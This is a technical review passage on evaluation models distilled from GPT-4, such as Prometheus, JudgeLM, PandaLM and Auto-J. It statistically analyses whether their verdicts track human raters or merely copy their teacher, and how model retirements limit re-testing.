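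### Three unlike models, one set of labels

Huang and colleagues suspected that a language model fine-tuned on judgements becomes a classifier, a program that only sorts inputs into fixed categories, and that it fits the quirks of its training data. To test this, they trained three quite different models on the training data of each of four judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus).

One judge model was the 7B version of Vicuna, an open chatbot, trained to write its verdict as text. Another was the same Vicuna, trained with the same prompts and settings, but with the part that picks the next word replaced by a new final layer that could output only a category or a number. The last was DeBERTa-v3-large, a model about 20 times smaller than Vicuna that is built to read text but not to write it. It also had a classification layer, and its input was limited to 512 tokens.

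| Judge | JudgeLM test (% agreement) | PandaLM test (% accuracy) | Auto-J test (% agreement) | Prometheus test, seen rubrics (correlation) | Prometheus test, new rubrics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published judge for that data | 82.39 | 68.97 | 53.6 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.44 | 72.37 | 47.6 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.16 | 70.87 | 46.8 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
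| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.30 | 72.27 | 31.7 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

The ability to write hardly mattered. DeBERTa did about as well as models 20 times its size on three of the four test sets and fell behind only on Auto-J's, where many items are too long for it. On Prometheus's data, the Vicuna that couldn't write feedback did slightly better than the one that could. This seems to conflict with a result from Kim and colleagues, whose 7B Prometheus dropped from 0.860 to 0.668 on the seen rubrics when they trained it to give a score without feedback. Their model may have done worse because it still had to pick a whole number with some randomness, while a model with a numerical output can give 3.4 when it is unsure, which helps its correlation.

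Huang and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with each other. On the Prometheus test set, the three students correlated at 0.954 to 0.977 with one another but at only 0.623 to 0.630 with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test set, where the labels are live verdicts, the F1 score was 83 to 85 between any two students and 64 to 65 between a student and GPT-4.

The 0.63 helps with the question that Kim and colleagues' figures left open, because it measures agreement with GPT-4's live verdicts on the kind of answer the students trained on, so only the label has changed. These students reach 0.81 to 0.85 against intended scores and 0.63 against live verdicts on the same answers. Prometheus reaches about 0.47 against live verdicts on other chatbots' answers. Changing the label and changing the data therefore seem to lower agreement by roughly the same amount, although the students here are not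 the same model as Prometheus 13B.

### Did they learn GPT-4's judging?

A little arithmetic shows how much of GPT-4's judging the students picked up. Suppose a student and GPT-4 both track the intended scores to some degree but have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other should then be the product of their correlations with the intended scores:

$$r_{\text{student, GPT-4}} = r_{\text{student, label}} \times r_{\text{GPT-4, label}}$$

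If the students had also learned GPT-4's way of grading, they would deviate from the labels in some of the same ways, and the observed correlation would be higher than this product. The table below applies the formula to Huang and colleagues' figures for the seen rubrics.

| Pair | Expected if they share only the labels | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna writing text, and GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Vicuna classifying, and GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
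| DeBERTa, and GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The two Vicunas | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna writing text, and DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Vicuna classifying, and DeBERTa | 0.71 | 0.98 |

The students agree with GPT-4 almost exactly as much as the intended scores do. When GPT-4 reads an answer and gives it a different score from the intended one, the students don't follow GPT-4. The students depart from the labels on nearly the same answers, and since they differ in size and design, the most likely common cause is the data.

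The experiment shows that a high correlation on Prometheus's in-domain test set is no evidence that a judge grades like GPT-4, because a small model that can't explain its verdicts gets nearly the same result. It doesn't prove that the students learned something shallow. GPT-4 sometimes misses its target score when it writes an answer, so nobody can recover the intended score perfectly from the text. Any three models that each learn to make the best possible guess will agree with one another more than they agree with the labels, and that guess might even be based on the answer's actual quality.

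Some of what Prometheus learned does apply outside its training domain, since it improved on its base model against live verdicts there. Huang and colleagues report the correlations between models only for in-domain test sets. Running DeBERTa on MT-Bench against live verdicts would be a sharper test. If it fell to the level of the untrained Llama while Prometheus stayed at 0.47, the larger model would have learned something about judging that the smaller one hadn't.

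It is also uncertain which GPT-4 Huang and colleagues compared the students with. They label it GPT-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version later than the one that produced Prometheus's training data, so part of the gap between the students and GPT-4 could be a difference between the two versions. But their figures for it on the Prometheus test set, 0.742 and 0.743, are identical to those Kim and colleagues published for GPT-4-0613, and the GPT-3.5 figures match too. They probably copied those rows, which leaves it unclear which version made the predictions behind the 0.63.

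The GPT-4 version is unlikely to change the conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' tests, live verdicts from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 correlated at 0.79 to 0.86. If the versions differed by as much here, a student that copied the older one perfectly would still correlate at about 0.8 with the newer one, well above the observed 0.63.

### Repeating the measurements without the teacher

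Rerunning GPT-4 would settle the question of versions, but OpenAI is retiring the models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, GPT-4-0314 went offline on 26 March 2026, and GPT-4-0613, which wrote Prometheus's training data, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The page lists GPT-4-1106-preview under both dates. In November 2026, none of the three was still on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdowns having happened. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

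JudgeLM's teacher is harder to trace. Zhu and colleagues give its version as "2023-03-15-preview" but use the same label for GPT-3.5, so the label can't identify a particular model.

The weights, training data and test data of all four judges are public, so researchers can still repeat the measurements that rely on stored labels. They can check whether Prometheus reaches 0.86 on Feedback Bench, for example, or how often JudgeLM matches GPT-4's recorded verdicts. But without access to the original GPT-4, nobody can get its verdicts on new answers or measure its self-consistency again. Researchers therefore can't run the most informative test of a judge's faithfulness to its teacher, which is to compare the two on answers unlike the training data.

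A newer model is a poor substitute for the GPT-4 teacher. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-4-0613, but a distilled judge's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol would show how closely it follows a stronger model that it never learned from. Even the March and June versions of GPT-4 differed. On Vicuna Bench, GPT-4-0613 correlated at 0.925 with its own earlier runs, while GPT-4-0314 correlated at only 0.833 with those same runs. If a distilled judge agreed less with a new reference model, the change of reference could explain part of the drop.

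OpenAI also plans to shut down newer teachers, including GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o, on 14 January 2027. Anyone who has trained a judge on their verdicts should have the teacher grade the test answers several times before then, and save every run along with the exact model name, prompt and settings. A single stored verdict per answer isn't enough to estimate the ceiling on agreement.

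## Measuring agreement with human raters

Human labels from 2023 will remain available for testing judge models even if OpenAI retires GPT-4. Agreement with people is also what most users of a judge care about. Developers of distilled judges collected human labels in very different ways, and their results range from matching GPT-4's agreement with people to no improvement over an untrained model.

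### The 45-item study

Kim and colleagues recruited nine crowd workers to compare Prometheus's scores with people's. The workers scored 45 answers, each with its own rubric, from MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench and the half of Feedback Bench with new rubrics, and none of the questions involved coding or maths. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with the workers' scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. Based on this evidence, the paper's abstract describes Prometheus as on par with GPT-4.

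Forty-five items leave a lot of room for chance. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation *r* from *n* items is to transform it, add a margin, and transform the two ends back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For Prometheus, *z* is 1.457 and the margin is 0.302. If the items are independent, the 95% intervals for correlation with human raters are about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus, 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4, and 0.11 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5. The study gives good evidence that Prometheus and GPT-4 both agree with human raters more than GPT-3.5 does on this kind of item, but it can't show which of the two is better.

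The 45 items also seem to have been easier than the test sets they came from. If two judges both correlate strongly with people, they have to correlate with each other to some extent. The lowest possible value is

$$r_{PG} \ge r_{PH}\,r_{GH} - \sqrt{(1-r_{PH}^2)(1-r_{GH}^2)}$$

where *P* is Prometheus, *G* is GPT-4 and *H* is the human scores. With 0.897 and 0.882, the minimum is 0.58. But on the full Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, Prometheus correlated with GPT-4 at only about 0.47. Dropping the coding and maths questions probably helped, since Kim and colleagues say those are where GPT-4 is hard to beat. The Feedback Bench items probably helped too, because GPT-4 wrote them to be spread evenly from bad to good. Luck may have done the rest. Whatever the mixture, 0.897 isn't the figure to expect on a chatbot's everyday answers.

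The same workers compared the feedback that two judges had written on each answer. They preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.57% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical. If three workers compared each pair on all 45 items, there were at most 135 comparisons, and the interval around 58.62% runs from about 50% to 67%, so the preference over GPT-4 could be due to chance.

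This design also carries a small risk of inflating the correlations, because a worker who reads a judge's feedback before settling on a score may move towards that judge's view. The workers also read GPT-3.5's feedback, though, and their scores stayed far from GPT-3.5's, so the effect can't have been very strong.

### Prometheus on larger sets of human preferences

Kim and colleagues also ran Prometheus on two larger datasets in which people had chosen between answers. Anthropic's HHH Alignment has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, plus a mixed category. The other dataset contains 3,360 human judgements from MT-Bench.

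Prometheus was trained only to score single answers, so it scored the two answers in each pair separately, with no reference answer. On HHH Alignment, Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring until one answer scored higher. On MT-Bench, they counted equal scores as a tie. They say that the comparison with models built for ranking isn't exactly fair and that they ran it only to see whether the training would carry over to ranking.

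| Judge | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench votes, ties counted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B (the base model) | 72.9 | 51.8 |
| Prometheus 7B | 80.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (the base model) | 73.8 | 52.3 |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 88.7 | 63.9 |

GPT-4 is well ahead on both tests. Prometheus is level with GPT-3.5, which it beat by half a point of correlation in the 45-item study. On HHH Alignment, Prometheus and GPT-3.5 differ by one pair (175 right against 174).

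Both results can be true. In the 45-item study, every judge had a detailed rubric and a reference answer, and Prometheus had trained on 100,000 examples in that format. On the larger tests, it had a broad criterion such as helpfulness and no reference answer. Kim and colleagues claimed parity with GPT-4 only for cases where a detailed rubric and a reference answer are supplied. The larger tests are a better guide for anyone who plans to use Prometheus without them.

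Training on GPT-4's output brought the judge closer to people. Prometheus 13B scored 5.4 points higher than its base model on both HHH Alignment and MT-Bench, which closed about a third of the gap to GPT-4 on the first and nearly half of it on the second. The HHH gain is weak evidence for a general improvement, though, because it amounts to 12 pairs out of 221 and the net gain comes entirely from honesty, where Prometheus got 46 of 61 pairs right and the base model got 34. Changes in the other categories cancelled out, with four pairs gained on helpfulness, three lost on harmlessness and one lost in the mixed category.

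Training on graded answers doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues trained a judge on 30,000 scored answers from FLASK, which uses only 12 broad criteria, and it did worse than its untrained base on both tests. Its score fell from 73.8% to 67.4% on HHH Alignment and from 52.3% to 46.9% on the MT-Bench votes.

### Prometheus 2 and its untrained base models

Prometheus 2 learned to compare pairs directly, so human preference data are a fairer test of it. The percentages below exclude pairs that people rated as ties, and the judges had no reference answers. Auto-J Eval, the in-domain test set of Auto-J, has 1,392 human-labelled pairs.

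| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench votes | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (the base model) | 67.42 | 63.82 | 60.94 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.66 | 70.78 | 75.07 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (the base model) | 77.38 | 71.42 | 73.50 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.52 | 71.96 | 79.98 |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.57 | 69.12 | 76.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.47 | 69.41 | 72.13 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 90.95 | 79.90 | 83.12 |
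| Claude 3 Opus | 94.57 | 77.65 | 82.92 |

Training on GPT-4's data improved the 7B model by 7 points on HHH Alignment, 7 on MT-Bench and 14 on Auto-J Eval. It improved the larger model, Mixtral, by 8 points on HHH Alignment, half a point on MT-Bench and 6.5 on Auto-J Eval. The half-point gain on MT-Bench is too small to distinguish from zero, especially as all the votes concern the same 80 questions. The larger judge still trails GPT-4 by 8 points there, and Mixtral could predict people's votes almost as well before it was trained to judge.

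Using a bigger base model raised agreement with human raters about as much as training the small one. The untrained Mixtral scores within a point of the trained 7B judge on MT-Bench, nearly 3 points higher on HHH Alignment, and 1.6 points lower on Auto-J Eval. A team should try the larger untrained model before training a small one.

Kim and colleagues found that untrained models often wrote verdicts that a program couldn't read. To keep the comparison fair, they reran those models until a readable verdict appeared, which they call impractical for regular use. Part of the benefit of training is that the judge reliably answers in the right format, and the accuracy figures don't reflect this.

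Mixtral's agreement with people depended on how it was trained. Training it only on the pairwise data, where it learned to pick the winner by GPT-4's intended scores, lowered its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 71.42% to 66.27%, although its agreement on HHH Alignment rose by nearly 7 points. Training it on both kinds of data at once gave 68.73% on MT-Bench, while training two separate models and merging their weights gave 71.96%.

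Kim and colleagues write that Prometheus 2 at least halves the gap between earlier open judges and proprietary ones on tests outside its training domain. That doesn't hold on MT-Bench without ties, where Auto-J trails GPT-4 by 10.8 points and Prometheus 2 8x7B trails it by 7.9. It holds for the same votes when ties are counted and the judges score each answer separately. Auto-J then gets 42.56%, Prometheus 2 8x7B gets 55.07% and GPT-4 gets 60.38%.

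Counting ties can reverse the ranking of judges. On Auto-J Eval, the larger Prometheus 2 scores 58.41% and GPT-4 52.80% with ties included, but GPT-4 leads by 3 points without them. A five-point scale produces many equal scores, and a judge gains or loses agreement depending on whether those match ties in the human ratings. The reversal is therefore little evidence of which judge assesses quality better.

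Using HHH Alignment alone would also be misleading. PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, scores 84.62% on it, almost as high as Prometheus 2 8x7B, but only 59.00% on the MT-Bench votes. The difference is probably because HHH Alignment is in-domain for PairRM.

### The test that PandaLM's makers built

Wang and colleagues put more effort into their human labels than most, hiring three trained experts from an annotation company to label every item independently. The experts chose the better of two answers, following instructions that covered correctness, conciseness, clarity, thoroughness and formality. The annotators' average kappas were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88, far higher than usual for judgements of taste.

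Much of that agreement comes from a filter. Wang and colleagues started with 2,500 items and removed those on which the annotators diverged significantly, on the grounds that these needed knowledge that was hard to obtain. About 1,000 remained. Removing disputed items raises kappa, and it also leaves out the cases where a judge would struggle most. If a judge matched people on 70% of the clear items and matched any one person on half of the contested ones, it would score about 58% on all 2,500.

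The test is also only partly new to PandaLM. Its instructions come from a separate set that people wrote, but its answers come from the same five model families, tuned in the same way, as the training answers.

Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter PandaLM performs comparably to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this test and that the 70-billion version surpasses both. The claim for the smaller model seems generous, because Huang and colleagues found that it scored 69% on the same test, nearly 7 points behind GPT-4. With about 1,000 items, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The two papers may have used different GPT-4 versions or prompts, either of which can change GPT-4's score by several points.

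Zhu and colleagues also ran JudgeLM on PandaLM's test and report state-of-the-art results, ahead of PandaLM itself. This is better evidence that JudgeLM agrees with people than the 90% headline figure is, because people outside the JudgeLM team chose the questions and labelled the answers. But because the test was filtered, the result only shows how JudgeLM does on comparisons that people find easy.

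Wang and colleagues also tested PandaLM on the task they had built it for, choosing training settings. They tuned five open models with the settings PandaLM's verdicts favoured, and again with the default settings of Alpaca, an earlier project. Human experts compared the two versions' answers to 170 instructions. On average, the models with PandaLM's settings won 79.8 comparisons and lost 25.2, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 gave them 47.0 wins and 26.2 losses. A judge that gets about three in ten individual verdicts wrong could therefore still pick settings that people clearly preferred. The experiment compared PandaLM's choice with only one default, so it doesn't show that another judge would have chosen worse.

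### JudgeLM marks answers badly and ranks models well

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) examined this contrast directly in *Judging the Judges*. They chose a task where people rarely disagree, so that they could attribute any disagreement to the judge. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset with short reference answers. Each judge saw the question, the reference answers and a model's response, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Three people labelled 1,200 of the responses, and their individual labels agreed with their majority label with a Scott's pi of 0.96.

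The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached a pi of 0.65 against the human labels, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.88 for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that had not been trained as judges. Since about 70% of the responses were correct, a pi of 0.65 means that JudgeLM agreed with people on roughly 85% of them. JudgeLM was built to compare two answers, but here it had to mark single answers right or wrong.

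JudgeLM did much better at ranking the nine models. The first version of *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave it a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B at 0.93. Thakur and colleagues highlighted this in the abstract. In the revised version, GPT-4 Turbo has 0.98, JudgeLM 0.95, and the two 70B Llama models 0.94 and 0.93. So JudgeLM still ranks the models about as well as the large Llama judges do, but it no longer beats GPT-4 Turbo.

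The percentages of answers that each judge marked correct show what happened.

| Model that answered | People | JudgeLM, first version | GPT-4 Turbo, first version | JudgeLM, revised | GPT-4 Turbo, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 68.5 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 83.8 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.8 | 60.5 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.3 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 73.0 |
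| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 57.3 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.8 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.5 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 48.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.0 | 41.5 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 54.5 |

In the first version, JudgeLM scored every model 10 to 24 points too low, yet it put only the bottom two in the wrong order. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were within 3 points of the human ones for eight of the nine models, but it underrated Mistral 7B instruct by 8 points and swapped Llama-2 70B chat with Mistral 7B. The human scores for the swapped models differed by only half a point, or two questions out of 400. Several neighboring models in the human ranking are that close, so a difference between 0.93 and 0.98 can come from a few questions.

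In the revised version, JudgeLM became lenient and scored eight of the nine models too high. The most likely cause is that Thakur and colleagues had by then based the judges' prompts on the guidelines they gave to human raters. A judge whose scores swing from far too strict to too lenient when the prompt's wording changes can't be trusted for absolute scores.

### How both results can hold

Thakur and colleagues use a simple model of a judge's mistakes. With probability $P_c$ the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer's quality and replies "correct" with a fixed probability $P_+$, a measure of its leniency. If a model truly answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, the share that the judge marks correct is, on average,

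$$\text{judge's score} = P_c\, s + (1 - P_c)\,P_+$$

The second term is the same for every model, so it shifts all the scores equally. The first term rises with *s*, so with enough questions a better model gets a higher score, even when $P_c$ is low. A judge that makes many mistakes of this kind will therefore still put the models in the right order.

The mistakes do have a cost, because they squeeze the models together. Thakur and colleagues estimate $P_c$ at 0.68 for JudgeLM, which would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.8. To detect the gap as reliably as a perfect judge, JudgeLM would need about 1/0.68², or just over twice, as many questions. (They also put its $P_+$ at 0.19, which implies an average score of about 54%. That is close to its scores in the first version but nowhere near the 75% average in the revised one, so the estimate may be out of date.)

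All of this depends on the judge making the same mistakes for every model, and JudgeLM doesn't quite. People rated the 13B and 7B chat versions of Llama-2 almost equally, at 56.5% and 56.0%. In the revised version, JudgeLM gave them 48.0% and 63.8%, a gap of nearly 16 points. A rank correlation barely reflects that gap because the two models only swap places.

The 13B chat model's style may be the reason. Only 0.25% of its responses matched a reference answer exactly, against 24% for the 7B chat model, so it probably added extra words to nearly every answer. If JudgeLM gave it lower scores for those extra words, the scoring errors depended on which model wrote the answer, and testing more questions wouldn't remove them.

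Ranking nine models that people scored from 56% to 92% is also an easy test. A string-matching rule that marks a response correct whenever it contains one of the reference answers got a rank correlation of 0.99, the highest of any judge in the revised version, even though its pi was only 0.64.

### Which kind of agreement a task needs

A researcher choosing between training settings, as Wang and colleagues were, adds up hundreds of verdicts and uses only the resulting ranking. Random mistakes mostly cancel, so a weak judge can be good enough if its mistakes don't favour one of the candidates. The number of test questions then matters as much as the judge's accuracy. With the 400 questions above, JudgeLM could easily separate GPT-4 Turbo from Llama-2 7B. It could not reliably separate two versions of one chatbot that differ by 2 points, because the judge's errors would shrink the gap to 1.4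 points and chance alone moves a single score by about 2 points.

Agreement on individual items matters when each verdict has its own consequence. If a company uses a judge to block bad answers before customers see them, each wrong verdict blocks a good answer or lets a bad one through, and correct verdicts on other answers don't make up for it. If a developer uses a judge to pick training examples, a chatbot trained on them will learn whatever the judge wrongly rewards. For these uses, the relevant figure is the pi of 0.65, not the 0.95.

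A company that reports "our model answers 80% of questions correctly" needs the judge's average to be right, but JudgeLM's average moved by about 21 points between two versions of the same study. Labelling a few hundred answers by hand would show how far off the judge is, though the company would have to repeat the check after every change of prompt.

### How far behind the proprietary judges

The larger Prometheus 2 trailed the better of two proprietary judges from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4-1106 and Claude 3 Opus, by 9 points on HHH Alignment, 8 on the MT-Bench votes and 3 on Auto-J Eval. The HHH Alignment result may overstate the gap, since Anthropic made both that benchmark and Claude and may have trained Claude on similar data.

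Those gaps may not hold in 2026. Both proprietary and open models have improved greatly since then, and a judge distilled today would start from a much stronger base model than Mixtral. The Mixtral results suggest that training on the teacher's verdicts helps a stronger base model less, at least on general preferences.

MT-Bench would be a poor benchmark for measuring the current gap, because GPT-4 already came within about 5 points of the upper bound there in 2023, with ties dropped. The votes have also been public since then, so newer models may have trained on them. A fair comparison would need several human labels per item, all newer than every judge being compared. It would also need results on the same items from each distilled judge's base model, without the judge training.

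## Telling agreement with people apart from agreement with GPT-4

A judge model that agrees with people may only be copying GPT-4, because GPT-4 and people often choose the same answer. An invented example shows how to check for this.

Suppose people and GPT-4 compare 1,000 pairs of answers without calling any ties, and they make the same choice on 800. Three judges compare the same pairs.

| Invented judge | Matches people on the 800 agreed pairs | Matches people on the 200 disputed pairs | Matches people overall | Matches GPT-4 overall |
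|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 680 | 20 | 70% | 86% |
| B | 600 | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| C | 780 | 120 | 90% | 86% |

Only pairs on which GPT-4 and people disagree can show whether a judge follows GPT-4 or people. Judges A and B match people equally often overall, but on the 200 disputed pairs, A agrees with GPT-4 180 times, while B agrees with GPT-4 and with people equally often. Judges A and C match GPT-4 equally often, although C agrees with people far more often.

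A little algebra recovers the result on disputed pairs from overall agreement rates. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and people agree, *H* the judge's agreement with people, *T* its agreement with GPT-4, and *v* the share of disputed pairs on which it sides with people. The agreed pairs add the same amount to *T* and *H*, so they cancel:

$$T - H = (1 - a)(1 - 2v)$$

For judge A, 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.2 × (1 − 2*v*), so *v* is 0.1. The formula works only if all three agreement rates come from the same pairs and the verdicts include no ties. A judge that can call a tie may match neither side on a disputed pair.

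### What published agreement rates imply

No study published by late 2026 seems to report a distilled judge's results on only the items where its teacher and people disagree. A few report enough to work out some of those results.

*How2Everything* (2026) describes How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts on whether how-to instructions contain a failure. On one set of human-labelled items, How2Judge differed from GPT-5 on 9.5% and from the human majority on 19.5%. There are only two labels, so whenever GPT-5 and the human majority differ, How2Judge must match one of them. If it matched the majority every time it differed from GPT-5, then GPT-5 and the majority differed on 29% of items, and How2Judge matched GPT-5 on 19.5 of every 29 of those, or 67%. If it sometimes differed from both, the share is higher.

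*DashArena* (2026) distilled Claude Opus 4.6 into DashJudge-8B, which compares analytic dashboards. On 99 pairs, DashJudge matched the human majority 79.8% of the time, Claude 78.8% and the base model before distillation 70.7%. On a separate set of 45 pairs, DashJudge matched Claude's labels 88.9% of the time. If that rate also held on the 99 pairs, DashJudge sided with Claude on about 15 of the 21 pairs where Claude and the human majority disagreed, and with people on 6. So a judge can gain nine points of agreement with people and still follow its teacher on most of the pairs where the teacher disagrees with them.

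By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' 33B JudgeLM model matched one person on 90.72% of pairs and GPT-4 on 89% to 90%. If these rates come from the same pairs, the model sided with the person slightly more often than with GPT-4 where the two disagreed, though GPT-4 may have influenced that person's labels.

*SAGE* (2026) trained a student judge to grade search results. On people search, the student's kappa was 0.81 with its teacher and 0.73 with people, while the teacher's kappa with people was 0.77. The paper treats the teacher's agreement with people as the effective upper bound for the student. That limit holds for mistakes the teacher makes consistently, but a student can agree with people more than its teacher does by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes, as JudgeLM may have done.

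### The same answers scored by GPT-4, Claude and people

Prometheus 2 shows the problem more clearly because Kim and colleagues compared each judge's scores with three sets of reference scores for the same answers. They used FLASK, with 2,000 answers to 200 prompts, and gave every judge a reference answer. GPT-4 here means the November 2023 version, and all figures are Pearson correlations.

| Judge | With GPT-4 | With Claude 3 Opus | With people |
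|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (untrained) | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.263 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.449 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.473 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (untrained) | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.617 | 0.561 | 0.545 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (untrained) | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.736 | 0.679 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | – | 0.573 |

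The larger Prometheus 2 correlates with people almost as well as Claude 3 Opus does. Kim and colleagues write that it halves the gap to GPT-4, measuring from Prometheus 13B, which they treat as the previous best open judge, with a correlation of 0.449. But their table gives a higher correlation, 0.473, for Auto-J, another open judge. Measured from Auto-J, Prometheus 2 closes 40% of the gap.

Both versions of Prometheus 2 correlate more strongly with GPT-4 than with people, but so do Mistral and Mixtral without the judge training. People's scores are probably noisier than GPT-4's, which would lower every judge's correlation with people. Comparing a judge's two correlations directly therefore can't show whether it learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

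### What pure copying predicts

Kim and colleagues didn't test for copying, but their correlations allow a rough calculation. Suppose a judge's scores consist of GPT-4's stable opinion of each answer plus random noise. The judge could then agree with people only because GPT-4 does, and its correlation with people would be

$$r_{JH} = \frac{r_{JG}\; r_{GH}}{r_{GG}}$$

*J* is the judge, *G* is GPT-4, *H* is the human scores, and $r_{GG}$ is GPT-4's consistency with itself. GPT-4's random errors lower both correlations in the numerator. A judge that copied only GPT-4's stable judgments wouldn't reproduce those errors, so the formula divides by $r_{GG}$ to correct for them.

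Kim and colleagues' earlier Prometheus paper reports a self-consistency of 0.835 on FLASK for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is not the version in the table. The Prometheus 2 paper measures the November version's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha and gets 0.8355, so using either figure gives nearly the same result. For the larger Prometheus 2, the numerator is 0.659 × 0.679 = 0.447, and dividing by 0.835 gives 0.536, compared with an observed correlation with people of 0.555.

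| Judge | Correlation with people if it only copied GPT-4 | Observed | Trained on GPT-4's data as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.536 | 0.555 | Yes |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.502 | 0.545 | Yes |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.376 | 0.449 | Yes |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.350 | 0.473 | Yes |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.393 | 0.420 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.364 | 0.377 | No |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.194 | 0.263 | No |
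| Claude 3 Opus | 0.599 | 0.573 | No |

The result for the larger Prometheus 2 is close to what pure copying predicts, but so are the results for Mixtral and Mistral, and Claude falls slightly below its prediction. None of these three was distilled from GPT-4, so a close match doesn't establish copying. The formula fits any judge that picks up nothing in people's scores beyond what GPT-4 picks up, whether the judge learned from GPT-4 or is just a weaker grader of the same general kind.

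A correlation with people well above the prediction is more informative, because a pure copy of GPT-4 couldn't reach it. Auto-J exceeds its prediction by 0.12, so some of its agreement with people doesn't come through GPT-4. Auto-J's makers used human labels to filter its training pairs, but this explains at most part of the excess, because its base model, Llama-2-Chat 13B, already exceeds its own prediction by 0.07 without any judge training.

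The predictions also depend on how Kim and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. If they averaged GPT-4's three scores for each answer before correlating them, the reference was steadier than a single run and the divisor should be about 0.94. The prediction for the larger Prometheus 2 would then drop to 0.48, and its actual 0.555 would be higher than copying GPT-4 would allow.

### Using Claude as a control

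A judge that inherited GPT-4's taste should depart from people's scores in the same direction as GPT-4. A *partial correlation* measures this by holding the human scores fixed:

$$r_{JG \cdot H} = \frac{r_{JG} - r_{JH}\, r_{GH}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{JH}^2)(1 - r_{GH}^2)}}$$

For the larger Prometheus 2 and GPT-4, this gives (0.659 − 0.555 × 0.679) / 0.611, or about 0.46. When GPT-4 scores an answer higher than people's scores would suggest, Prometheus 2 tends to do the same. On its own, that would look like good evidence that Prometheus 2 inherited this tendency from GPT-4.

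The results for Claude undermine this inference. Claude's partial correlation with GPT-4 is 0.58 and Prometheus 2's is 0.46, so a model from another company shares GPT-4's departures from people's judgments more than the model trained on GPT-4's verdicts does. Prometheus 2's partial correlation with Claude is almost as high, at 0.45, though Claude had no part in its training. Even Mixtral without judge training has partial correlations of 0.30 with GPT-4 and 0.34 with Claude.

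Two judges can depart from a person's scores in the same way without sharing any errors. Suppose each judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with the true quality of the answers, the person's scores correlate with it at only 0.7, and all three make independent errors. The judges then correlate with each other at 0.81 and with the person at 0.63. Their partial correlation, controlling for the person's scores, is (0.81 − 0.63²) / (1 − 0.63²), or 0.68. The judges depart from the person's scores together because both are closer to the true quality than the person is.

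The judges also share the influence of the reference answer. Kim and colleagues showed each judge the same one. Without it, the larger Prometheus 2's correlation with people falls from 0.555 to 0.411, and GPT-4's falls from 0.679 to 0.616. If a reference answer stresses something that people don't care about, every judge that relies on it will make the same mistake.

### How far training moved each judge

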